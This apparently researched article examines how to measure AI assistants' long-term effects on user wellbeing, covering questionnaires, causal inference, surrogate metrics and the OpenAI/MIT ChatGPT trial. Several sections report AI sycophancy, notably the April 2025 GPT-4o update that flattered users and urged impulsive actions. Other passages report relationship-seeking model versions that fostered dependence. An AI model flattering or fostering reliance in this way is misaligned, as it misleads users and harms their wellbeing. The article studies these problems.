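# Measuring the long-term wellbeing effects of using AI assistants

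## What wellbeing means for an assistant, and how it is measured

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions, draft text and hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are general-purpose assistants that people use mostly for information, writing and work. Other companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, as friends or partners. People also use general-purpose assistants for companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI in the past year for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 8% did so every week. Of that third, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant for this, and only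 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

Wellbeing means how well a person's life is going for them. Researchers measure it by mood, life satisfaction, sense of purpose and social connection. AI developers now say that a good assistant should serve its users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests. Checking this requires an outcome measure, which is a measure of the user's life taken outside the conversation, such as a loneliness score some weeks later. Developers can most easily collect satisfaction signals, which come during use or just after it, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit. Satisfaction signals can be good when outcome measures are poor, or the reverse, for reasons the next section explains.

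### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, dated January 2026, is the fuller of the two main statements. It describes the values and conduct that the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the heading of helpfulness, the company asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user". This is the hardest of its statements to check, because flourishing has no single measure and long-term effects appear well after a conversation ends. Researchers can observe it only by comparing people who had this assistant with similar people who had something else, to see whether the first group scores better on mood, life satisfaction and contact with others some months later.

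Anthropic is more specific about reliance, which it considers acceptable when it is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Relying on an assistant for code does no harm to someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but it may harm someone who has said they want to get better at programming. Researchers can test for this by asking users, when they are not using the assistant, what they want to do for themselves, and then looking at what they hand over. Someone who says he wants to write his own job applications but has delegated the last nine has not endorsed his reliance. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. Researchers can track those other sources by comparing how many people the user can turn to before and after using Claude.

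Anthropic also wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because we value their company and not out of compulsion. Counting return visits cannot separate those motives, but a questionnaire can try to, for instance by asking whether the person has tried to cut down and failed. Finally, Anthropic wants people to leave a conversation "feeling better off". This is the easiest aim to test, since it takes only mood ratings before and after, but it is also the weakest measure of wellbeing, because an alcoholic drink would often raise the rating too.

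The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* bars the assistant from pursuing revenue or upselling on the company's behalf. The rule is at the "root" level, so neither outside developers nor users can override it. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI described the same rule as a commitment to optimize for user benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A company can measure time on site from its server logs, but to learn whether that time was beneficial, it would have to lengthen sessions for a random half of its users and compare their lives with those of the other half.

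OpenAI added a second root-level rule, "Respect real-world ties", in the same October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the rule discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, and its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI has updated the document twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly with additions about teenagers, and lists no change to this rule in its notes on those updates. Based on the rule, researchers can look for the discouraged language in transcripts, and can follow users to measure their loneliness, their contact with other people and their distress when the chatbot is unavailable.

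The difference between those two sorts of observation matters because what the companies have described so far is mostly on the transcript side and concerns how the product behaves. Anthropic has described how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and how the company has reduced sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to affirm users' views and choices whether or not they deserve it. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions and appointed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to help define healthy interaction. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and a company can narrow that gap by testing its models. But those tests don't show how a model's behaviour affects users' lives. Less flattery may well leave people better off, but supporting that hypothesis requires data on the people themselves.

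### Three meanings of wellbeing

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a life go well, so questionnaires on wellbeing measure different things. Researchers who define wellbeing as feeling good, with more pleasure than pain, ask about recent moods. Others think a life goes well when the person living it judges it to be good by their own standards. They usually ask people to place their life on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. The oldest view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that wellbeing means functioning well, which includes having purpose, competence, close relationships and some control over one's affairs, whatever one's mood.

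Anthropic's constitution includes all three views of wellbeing without choosing among them. People should leave "feeling better off" (mood), and their reliance should be of a kind they would endorse on reflection (judgment). Anthropic also counts support for a person's growth and encouragement of genuine connection as signs of real care (functioning). But it says that Claude should not impose its own notion of what is good for different individuals. That fits best with the second view, where the user sets the standard, and least well with the third, because somebody has to define functioning well, and a user who has happily stopped cooking, writing or seeing cousins may disagree with the definition.

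Each view also has a known weakness as a measure. Moods are temporary, and a person having a bad month can still be living well. People's judgments of their lives as a whole change slowly and adapt to their expectations, so someone who has stopped expecting to have friends may rate a friendless life as fine. A list of functions avoids both problems, but someone other than the person being assessed decides what belongs on it.

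An assistant could raise one kind of wellbeing and lower another. A student who hands every essay to a chatbot might have calmer evenings and good marks, which raise her mood and life satisfaction, while her ability to build an argument does not improve. A widower who talks to a chatbot each night might feel less alone and therefore stop going to his choir. Researchers call the second pattern displacement, in which time with a machine or help from it replaces contact with people.

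Trials have begun to find small divergences between measures of an assistant's effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. At the end, participants were on average very slightly less lonely, but they also socialized very slightly less with real people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain either change. Still, a researcher who measured only one of these outcomes would have missed that loneliness improved while socializing worsened. Kirk and colleagues found a sharper split. Over four weeks, people rated versions of Meta's model Llama-3.1-70B that sought a relationship with them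 as more likeable than versions that didn't. They were also sadder when the conversations ended, and the month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health.

### The questionnaires

Most of the research relies on a handful of short questionnaires. A questionnaire is valid when there is evidence that it measures what it claims to. For example, people diagnosed with depression should score higher on a depression questionnaire than people without the diagnosis. It is reliable when a person who hasn't changed gets about the same score twice. A questionnaire that is valid and reliable for one population and purpose may not stay so when it is used for another, or when a researcher replaces the word "partner" with "chatbot".

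| Scale | Sample item | Answers and score | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8-item version | "I lack companionship" | Never (1) to often (4); 1 to 4 in the ChatGPT trial, where higher is lonelier | None stated |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, 6-item version | "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?" | None (0) to nine or more (5); 0 to 5 in the ChatGPT trial, where higher means more contact | A typical month |
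| WHO-5 (World Health Organization) | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | At no time (0) to all of the time (5); the sum times four gives 0 to 100, where higher is better | Last two weeks |
| PHQ-4 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" | Not at all (0) to nearly every day (3); sum 0 to 12, where higher is worse | Last two weeks |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | How sad the user felt when conversations ended (from Kirk and colleagues) | 1 to 5 in the ChatGPT trial, where higher is more dependent | Varies; weekly in Kirk's trial |
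| Problematic use of a chatbot | Typically, whether the person has tried to cut down and failed | 1 to 5 in the ChatGPT trial, where higher is worse | Varies |

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking the company one wants, so a person can be lonely while living with others. That is why Fang and colleagues paired the UCLA scale with a measure of contact. The pairing has become more useful since chatbots arrived. Another UCLA item reads "I can find companionship when I want it", and its designers, writing in the 1980s, meant companionship with people. Somebody who talks to Replika every evening may now truthfully agree with it, and so get a better loneliness score while seeing nobody. Whether this is a fault in the scale or a real improvement depends on which of the three views of wellbeing one takes. The Lubben scale avoids this ambiguity because it counts relatives and friends.

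This scale can miss changes in social contact. Its answer options are none, one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more, so a one-step change can mean one more person or five. Participants in the ChatGPT trial started at an average of 3.23, which corresponds to three or four people per question. Because the scale counts people rather than hours, someone who still hears from the same four friends each month keeps the same score even if their conversations shrink from an evening to ten minutes. Over a trial of a few weeks, AI use could therefore displace some social contact without changing the score.

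The WHO-5 measures positive wellbeing, while the PHQ-4 screens for distress. The WHO-5 consists of five positive statements, and its score can rise well beyond the point of merely not being ill. Clinicians often treat a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression. The PHQ-4 has two questions on anxiety and two on low mood. A contented person already scores 0, the minimum, so the PHQ-4 can detect harm from an assistant but not an increase in contented people's happiness. Both questionnaires cover the previous two weeks, so a survey at the end of a four-week trial describes only its second half, and one good conversation the day before should have little effect on the score.

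None of these four questionnaires mentions technology, and researchers validated them on general, older or clinical populations well before people had chatbots to talk to. They need no rewording for a chatbot study, and their results can be compared with decades of other work. The same is not true of the measures of emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence means distress at losing access to the chatbot together with a felt need for it. The ChatGPT trial measured it with a questionnaire adapted from one about dependence on a romantic partner, and evidence that the original works for human relationships doesn't show that the adapted version works for chatbots. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended, though one question about sadness captures little of what dependence means.

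Problematic use means compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life, such as sleep or work. The scale in the ChatGPT trial is probably the better fit for its subject, since its designers wrote and tested it for ChatGPT users, drawing on research into compulsive internet use and gaming. But the scale is new, and nobody yet knows what score predicts trouble a year later. Fang and colleagues also report its range inconsistently, as 1 to 5 when they describe the measure and as 1 to 4 when they report the first scores.

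Those first scores raise two further problems. People cannot depend on a chatbot they have not used, so the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of the trial. Any effect of that week is already in the starting score, so an analysis that adjusts for the starting score removes it. Nearly everyone also started near the bottom of the scale. Dependence averaged 1.45 on its 1-to-5 scale and problematic use 1.20, where 1 is the lowest possible answer. Averages this low can hardly fall, and a small rise may come from a few people whose scores rose a lot while everyone else's stayed the same. Those few people matter most for the question of harm, so a good report shows the whole distribution.

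### Compared with what?

Suppose a person's loneliness score is 2.5 after a month with an assistant. To know how the assistant affected them, we need to know what their score would have been without it. Let $Y_1$ be their score after the month with the assistant, and $Y_0$ the score they would have had after the same month without it. The effect on that person is $Y_1 - Y_0$, which nobody can observe because the same person can't spend the same month both with and without the assistant.

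A claim about wellbeing also has to specify what the assistant is being compared with. To claim that users are better off for having Claude, one has to compare Claude with whatever they would have used instead, which may be another chatbot, a friend, a diary or television. To claim that a less sycophantic version is better for people, one only has to compare the two versions. Fang and colleagues compared ways of using one assistant, by text or voice and on different topics, so their design can't show the effect of having no assistant at all. Kirk and colleagues compared five versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also recruited a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation and came back a month later, which is about as close to no use as a study can get while still having every participant talk to the model.

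The tempting shortcut is to compare people who use a chatbot a lot with people who do not. The gap between them has two parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{average effect on heavy users} + (\bar{Y}_0^{\text{heavy}} - \bar{Y}_0^{\text{light}})$$

The term in brackets is the difference that would exist even if nobody had used a chatbot. It reflects self-selection, because people who choose to use a chatbot a lot already differ from those who do not.

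Participants in the ChatGPT trial began with an average loneliness score of 2.22 and a standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores between people, of 0.77. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 similar people start talking with a chatbot for an hour a day, and that these 200 were already lonelier, averaging 2.62 against 2.12 for the rest. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, a survey a month later will find the heavy users half a point lonelier, a gap of 0.65 SD.

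Suppose a coin flip now decides who gets the chatbot, so that five hundred people get it and five hundred do not. About a hundred of the lonelier people land in each group, so both groups start near 2.22. Within the limits of chance, the groups also match on everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the chatbot adds 0.08 to loneliness, the groups end at 2.30 and 2.22, and the effect is 0.08 divided by 0.77, or 0.10 SD. Randomization shrinks the bracket in the formula towards zero, so the remaining gap between the groups is an estimate of the effect.

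Randomization covers only what the researchers assigned. In the ChatGPT trial they assigned nine combinations of text or voice and topic, but left people to decide how long to talk beyond the daily five minutes. Average daily use ran from about one minute to nearly 28. Self-selection could therefore help explain why Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as they did, helps but doesn't account for later events. Someone whose marriage breaks up in the second week may talk to the chatbot more, and be lonelier, because of the breakup. Adjusting for minutes when comparing the assigned groups creates another problem, because the assignment itself changed the minutes. People with the more expressive voice talked for about six minutes a day, and people with text for just over four. If a design keeps people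 talking longer, and longer talk does harm, that harm is part of the design's effect, and adjusting for minutes removes it from the estimate.

Dropout can also undo the benefit of randomization. If the people whom the chatbot upsets drop out, those who remain will look fine. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of the repeated-use group and 87% of the single-conversation group finished, which is good for a month-long study but leaves the final scores of roughly one person in eight unknown.

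### How large, and decided when

Researchers report effects in SDs so that they can compare results from a 1-to-4 scale with results from a 0-to-100 scale. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the 0.10 SD in the example is half the size of a small effect. It amounts to 0.64 of a point in total over the eight UCLA questions, equivalent to about two people in three moving one answer by one step. If one person were picked at random from each group, the chance that the chatbot user was the lonelier of the two would be about 53%, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A difference that size is too small to notice in any one person's life and hard to detect without a very large trial, though it could still matter to a company with a very large number of users.

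Reporting effects in SDs can also mislead. An average rise of 0.10 SD in loneliness could mean that everyone became slightly lonelier, or that one person in ten became lonelier by a full SD and the others did not change. A developer should respond quite differently to these two cases. The size of an SD also depends on how much people differ to begin with. In the ChatGPT trial, problematic use had an SD of only 0.35, so a shift of 0.035 on that scale equals 0.10 SD, as does a shift of 0.077 in loneliness. Kirk and colleagues mostly report points on scales from 0 to 100, which cannot be compared with SDs without knowing the spread of the answers.

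Even in a randomized trial, researchers who make many comparisons can find the effects they hope for by chance. A trial with nine groups and four outcomes allows 144 comparisons between pairs of groups. If the chatbot had no effect on anything, and researchers counted as a finding any result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, they could still expect about seven findings. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a trial by publishing a dated plan of the main outcomes, comparisons and analysis before they see the data. Readers can then tell which results were predicted. Kirk and colleagues preregistered their four-week trial and also applied a statistical correction for the number of tests they ran. Patterns that researchers notice afterwards are still worth reporting if they are labelled as exploratory. Fang and colleagues do this with their finding that people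 who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, which other researchers could test in a preregistered study.

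## Why user satisfaction can diverge from later wellbeing

A trial that follows people's lives takes weeks or months, and developers change their models faster than that. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024, or roughly one every ten weeks. For most decisions about how an assistant behaves, a satisfaction signal is the only evidence a developer can get in time. Satisfaction signals also help train the model.

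### How satisfaction signals shape a model

Developers take a model that has learned to predict text, train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the *Model Spec*, and whether users like it. The weight on each score matters most when the scores conflict, as when a user would prefer a wrong answer.

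Paired preferences are a common source of such scores. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

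When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. If people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the flattering one scores about 0.2 higher on a log-odds scale. No single rater would notice a bias that small, but the reward model applies it to every answer it scores, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well.

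Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from real users, but only from those who choose to press the button. Developers can use the ratings as another reward signal or to monitor quality. Companies look at return visits later, in A/B tests, where they give a new version to a small random group of users and compare their ratings and habits with those of people on the old version. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

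| Signal | What the company records | Where it has an effect | Time it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired preference | Which of two answers a person picks | Training, and A/B tests | One answer, judged within minutes |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A user's verdict on an answer | Training, and A/B tests | Usually one answer, judged at once |
| Retention in an A/B test | Whether users come back | The decision to launch | Days or weeks, seldom over three months |

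The last row draws on *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. It describes typical tests as running from three days to three months. Random assignment protects these tests from self-selection, but a company that measures return visits learns only that people came back, not how the rest of their week went.

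### How a good rating can go with a bad outcome

People often do things in the moment that they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

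They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. An impulsive self reacts to each item, and with probability $p$ it moves straight on to the next one without thinking. The researchers call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. A reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The averages are then:

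$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the part that continues only on impulse. Suppose $v$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8. With no moreishness, the user looks at five items and gains 5. A company could double the session to ten items by making the content worthwhile for longer, with $q$ at 0.9, and the user would then gain 10. It could also double the session by raising moreishness, $p$, to 5/6, but the five extra items would cancel the gain from the first five, leaving a net benefit of zero. A company that saw only session length could not tell these cases apart, even if it cared only about its users' good. If moreishness rose any further, the reflective self would expect to lose by opening the app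 and would quit, so engagement would rise with moreishness up to that point and then drop to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about feeds, but a chatbot that ends each answer with a tempting follow-up question could work similarly. In their model, return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A return visit therefore suggests that the user expects some benefit, but it doesn't show that this version benefits them more than a less tempting one would. The model also leaves out how, in addiction, past use changes the way a person feels with and without the product. For example, someone may come back every evening because evenings without the chatbot have become harder to bear.

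Several effects build up only with repetition, and the best measured examples come from older products. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the news feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. Microsoft once deliberately showed some Bing users worse search results. They worked harder at rephrasing their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Both experiments measured activity rather than wellbeing, but they show that an effect can change direction after a normal test would have ended.

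An assistant could do harm slowly. One generous comment on a weak business plan does little harm, but a year of them might leave someone worse at telling a good plan from a bad one. A person comparing two answers side by side can't see that cumulative effect. Novelty can also affect satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of friendlier models faded over their four-week study.

Satisfaction ratings also leave out harms that occur outside the conversation. Suppose a man describes an argument with his wife to a chatbot, which takes his side. He may well give the response a thumbs-up, but his wife can't rate it. If he talks to the chatbot for an hour instead of phoning his sister, his rating covers only the chatbot conversation. Users may also misjudge the conversation itself. Anthropic has found that they tend to give higher ratings to Claude conversations that risk weakening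 their judgement.

### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

A developer who launches the better-rated version in the hope that it will leave users better off is treating satisfaction as a surrogate, which is an early measure used in place of a later outcome that is slow or costly to observe. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, for example by measuring whether a drug shrinks tumours when they want to know whether it extends lives. The statistician Ross Prentice set out the standard criterion for them in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). If $Z$ is the treatment a person received, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the later outcome, he required that

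$$Y \perp Z \mid S$$

This means the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once we know a person's surrogate score, also knowing which treatment they had does not help us predict how they will fare.

Correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is a much weaker condition. Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* describes what happened when doctors relied on it. Among people who have had a heart attack, those with irregular heartbeats have an almost fourfold higher risk of dying from heart complications. American regulators approved three drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, and more than 200,000 people a year took them. When researchers later ran a trial that counted deaths, 63 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 in the matching placebo group. The drugs presumably killed people through some effect other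 than the one on irregular beats.

The same thing can happen with an assistant. The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that a new version changes a user's wellbeing according to this rule, with satisfaction and wellbeing both in SDs:

$$\text{wellbeing change} = 0.2 \times \text{satisfaction change} - 0.1 \times \text{hours of human contact displaced per week}$$

The new version raises satisfaction by 0.3 and displaces one hour of contact a week. The extra satisfaction adds 0.06 SD to wellbeing and the lost hour takes away 0.10 SD, so users' wellbeing falls by 0.04 SD. If the version had displaced less than 36 minutes a week, their wellbeing would have risen.

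Satisfied users are still better off on average. Among people on the same version, a user who is one SD more satisfied has wellbeing 0.2 SD higher. If half of all users had the new version and the company surveyed everyone, it would find almost the same slope, about 0.19. But satisfaction fails Prentice's criterion. Of two equally satisfied people, one on each version, the one with the new version is 0.1 SD worse off because of the hour that their satisfaction score doesn't reflect.

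One remedy is to measure more things early. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a single prediction of the later outcome. Researchers observe how a treatment changes the early measures in an experiment, and how the same measures relate to the later outcome in a separate group of people. In the simplest case, they multiply the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in predicting the outcome, and add up the results. With satisfaction alone, the index for the hypothetical version would predict a gain of 0.06. If the company also asked people how many hours they spent with others, the index would correctly predict a loss of 0.04.

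The method rests on three assumptions. People must have received the treatment at random, or as good as at random. The early measures must together meet Prentice's criterion. The two groups must also be comparable, so that people with the same early scores go on to have the same outcomes on average. Comparability is hard to assume for assistants, since survey results from people who used ChatGPT for homework in 2024 may not apply to people who confide in its successor. Prentice's criterion is even harder to check, because researchers can't test it without observing the treatment and the later outcome in the same people. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026), treatments commonly affect outcomes through channels that bypass the surrogate.

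The weights can also be wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a surrogate can fail even when the whole effect passes through it, if something else influences both the early and the later measure. For example, cheerful people may rate everything higher and also be doing better in life. If cheerfulness accounted for half of the 0.2 slope in the hypothetical, the extra satisfaction would raise later wellbeing by only 0.03, and the new version would lower it by 0.07 overall.

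Athey and colleagues tested their index on data from a Californian job-training programme that followed people for nine years. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first year and a half of employment, earnings and welfare records. The prediction came close to the true long-run effect. They recommend building a library of such tests, so that researchers learn which early measures work for which kinds of treatment. For assistants, this would mean running several long trials that record both user ratings and wellbeing, then checking whether early ratings predicted later wellbeing.

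### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. The company said the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential.

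OpenAI's GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

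The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of people who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this group preferred the update's answers to those of the other candidate versions and was more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

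Some staff who tried the model by hand had also said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. If the employees are right, the company gave more weight to user signals than to a warning from its own staff.

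Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test some models with volunteers first and to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness and cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

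Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of satisfaction, taken over a longer period. The measures OpenAI has described would probably have caught this update, but they would not show whether a subtler update was making people lonelier.

OpenAI's two accounts of the episode show that ratings diverged from the company's own standards, but not that they diverged from wellbeing, because neither account reports any measure of users' lives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Those cases have no comparison group, and most cannot be due to an update that lasted a few days. The version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and it remained the default for months.

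### The case for trusting ratings

Users can often tell whether an assistant has helped them. They can see whether the code runs or the letter gets a reply, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions mean users are better off when the company improves the content without making it harder to stop using. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update began with users complaining publicly, within a day or two, that it was absurdly flattering.

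Short tests also predict the results of longer ones quite well. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought it rare for an effect to change from good to bad over time. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later reversed.

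This is strong evidence about the measures that platforms care about, such as whether people keep watching or searching. It is much weaker evidence about wellbeing, because a product can hold people's attention for two months, or two years, without improving their lives. The workshop also found that reversals cluster in a few areas, including changes to content quality, which is arguably where sycophancy belongs. A signal can also stop being informative once a company targets it. One participant described a platform that finds that users who are active after seven days tend to stay, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise seven-day activity without giving people any more reason to stay. Thumbs-up data may have become less informative in a similar way when OpenAI used it to train the model as well as to judge it.

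Overriding users' preferences can also hurt them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts judged it safer, while some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of daily users, still used it every day. Some of them may have depended on it in a way they would not endorse on reflection, and others may have lost something that was good for them. Neither their complaints nor a developer's opinion that a less agreeable model is healthier is enough to distinguish the two groups.

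How much weight a rating deserves depends on what the person asked for. Someone who wanted a spreadsheet formula can judge the answer within a minute, and overruling them would usually be a mistake. Someone who asked whether to leave a marriage may not find out for years whether the advice was good, so their thumbs-up mostly reflects how the conversation felt. Developers have reason to rely on other judges in such cases, but those judges need checking too. OpenAI's staff were right that the April 2025 update felt off, but finding out how often such hunches predict what happens to users would require the long-run measurements that ratings also lack.

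## The OpenAI and MIT trial of four weeks of ChatGPT use

The trial by Fang and colleagues measured some things that ratings don't, though over weeks rather than years. Newspapers have cited it as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers have published two versions of their results, which differ on whether the form of the chatbot matters. Interpreting the results requires separating what the researchers assigned to participants from what participants chose.

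### What the participants did

The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults, and 981 completed the study. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and paid them $100. The first version of the paper came out in March 2025, so the trial ended before the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, which OpenAI withdrew that April.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode of interacting with the chatbot and a kind of topic. Some people typed, some spoke to a voice with a neutral manner, and some spoke to a more expressive voice that the researchers called engaging. People in the open-ended groups could discuss anything, those in the personal groups talked about their own lives, and those in the non-personal groups kept to impersonal subjects. Combining the three modes with the three kinds of topic gives nine groups, of about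 109 people each if they were equal in size. Researchers can use everyone's data twice, comparing about 327 people per mode, whatever the topic, and about 327 people per topic, whatever the mode.

Typing about impersonal subjects is close to ordinary use of a general-purpose assistant, while talking about one's own life to an expressive voice is more like using a companion chatbot. The open-ended groups are harder to place, because some participants presumably talked about their marriages and others about recipes. The March analysis used these groups as the baseline for the other topics. Comparing personal with non-personal conversations directly would have been easier to interpret.

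Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, using the scales described in the first section. They adjusted each person's final scores for their first scores, which they took at the start for loneliness and socializing and after a week for dependence and problematic use.

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. That is about two and a half hours over the four weeks. Some people use a chatbot for that long in one evening, and we can learn little about them from the trial.

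### Two versions of the results

In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used voice tended to end up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. This apparent advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence, and non-personal ones with more dependence among heavy users.

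The researchers later revised the paper as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Its abstract reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on any of the four outcomes. The conditions did change how both the chatbot and the participants behaved in the conversations. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes than those who chose to use it less, whichever version they had.

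The main change is that the conclusions rest on a different comparison. The March results for voice came from an analysis that held minutes of use constant. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper that also analyses ChatGPT conversations, includes this condition in its summary of the trial, linking voice to better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration". Comparing the assigned groups directly estimates the effect of getting voice instead of text, while holding minutes constant estimates what the effect would be if people also talked for equally long, which they did not.

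Adjusting for minutes of use can hide any harm that a design does by keeping people talking, and it can also make a design that has no effect look beneficial. People with the engaging voice talked for about six minutes a day, while people who typed used ChatGPT for just over four. Five minutes a day was therefore light use in the voice group but heavy use in the text group. If lonelier people talk for longer in either mode, a comparison at five minutes matches less lonely voice users with lonelier text users, so voice looks better even if it does nothing. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes some of this bias, but not the part that comes from events during the month.

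The same problem affects the finding that the advantage of voice faded with heavy use. The trial did not assign anyone to heavy use, so those who talked to a neutral voice for 20 minutes a day may have differed from those who typed for 20 minutes a day in ways unrelated to voice.

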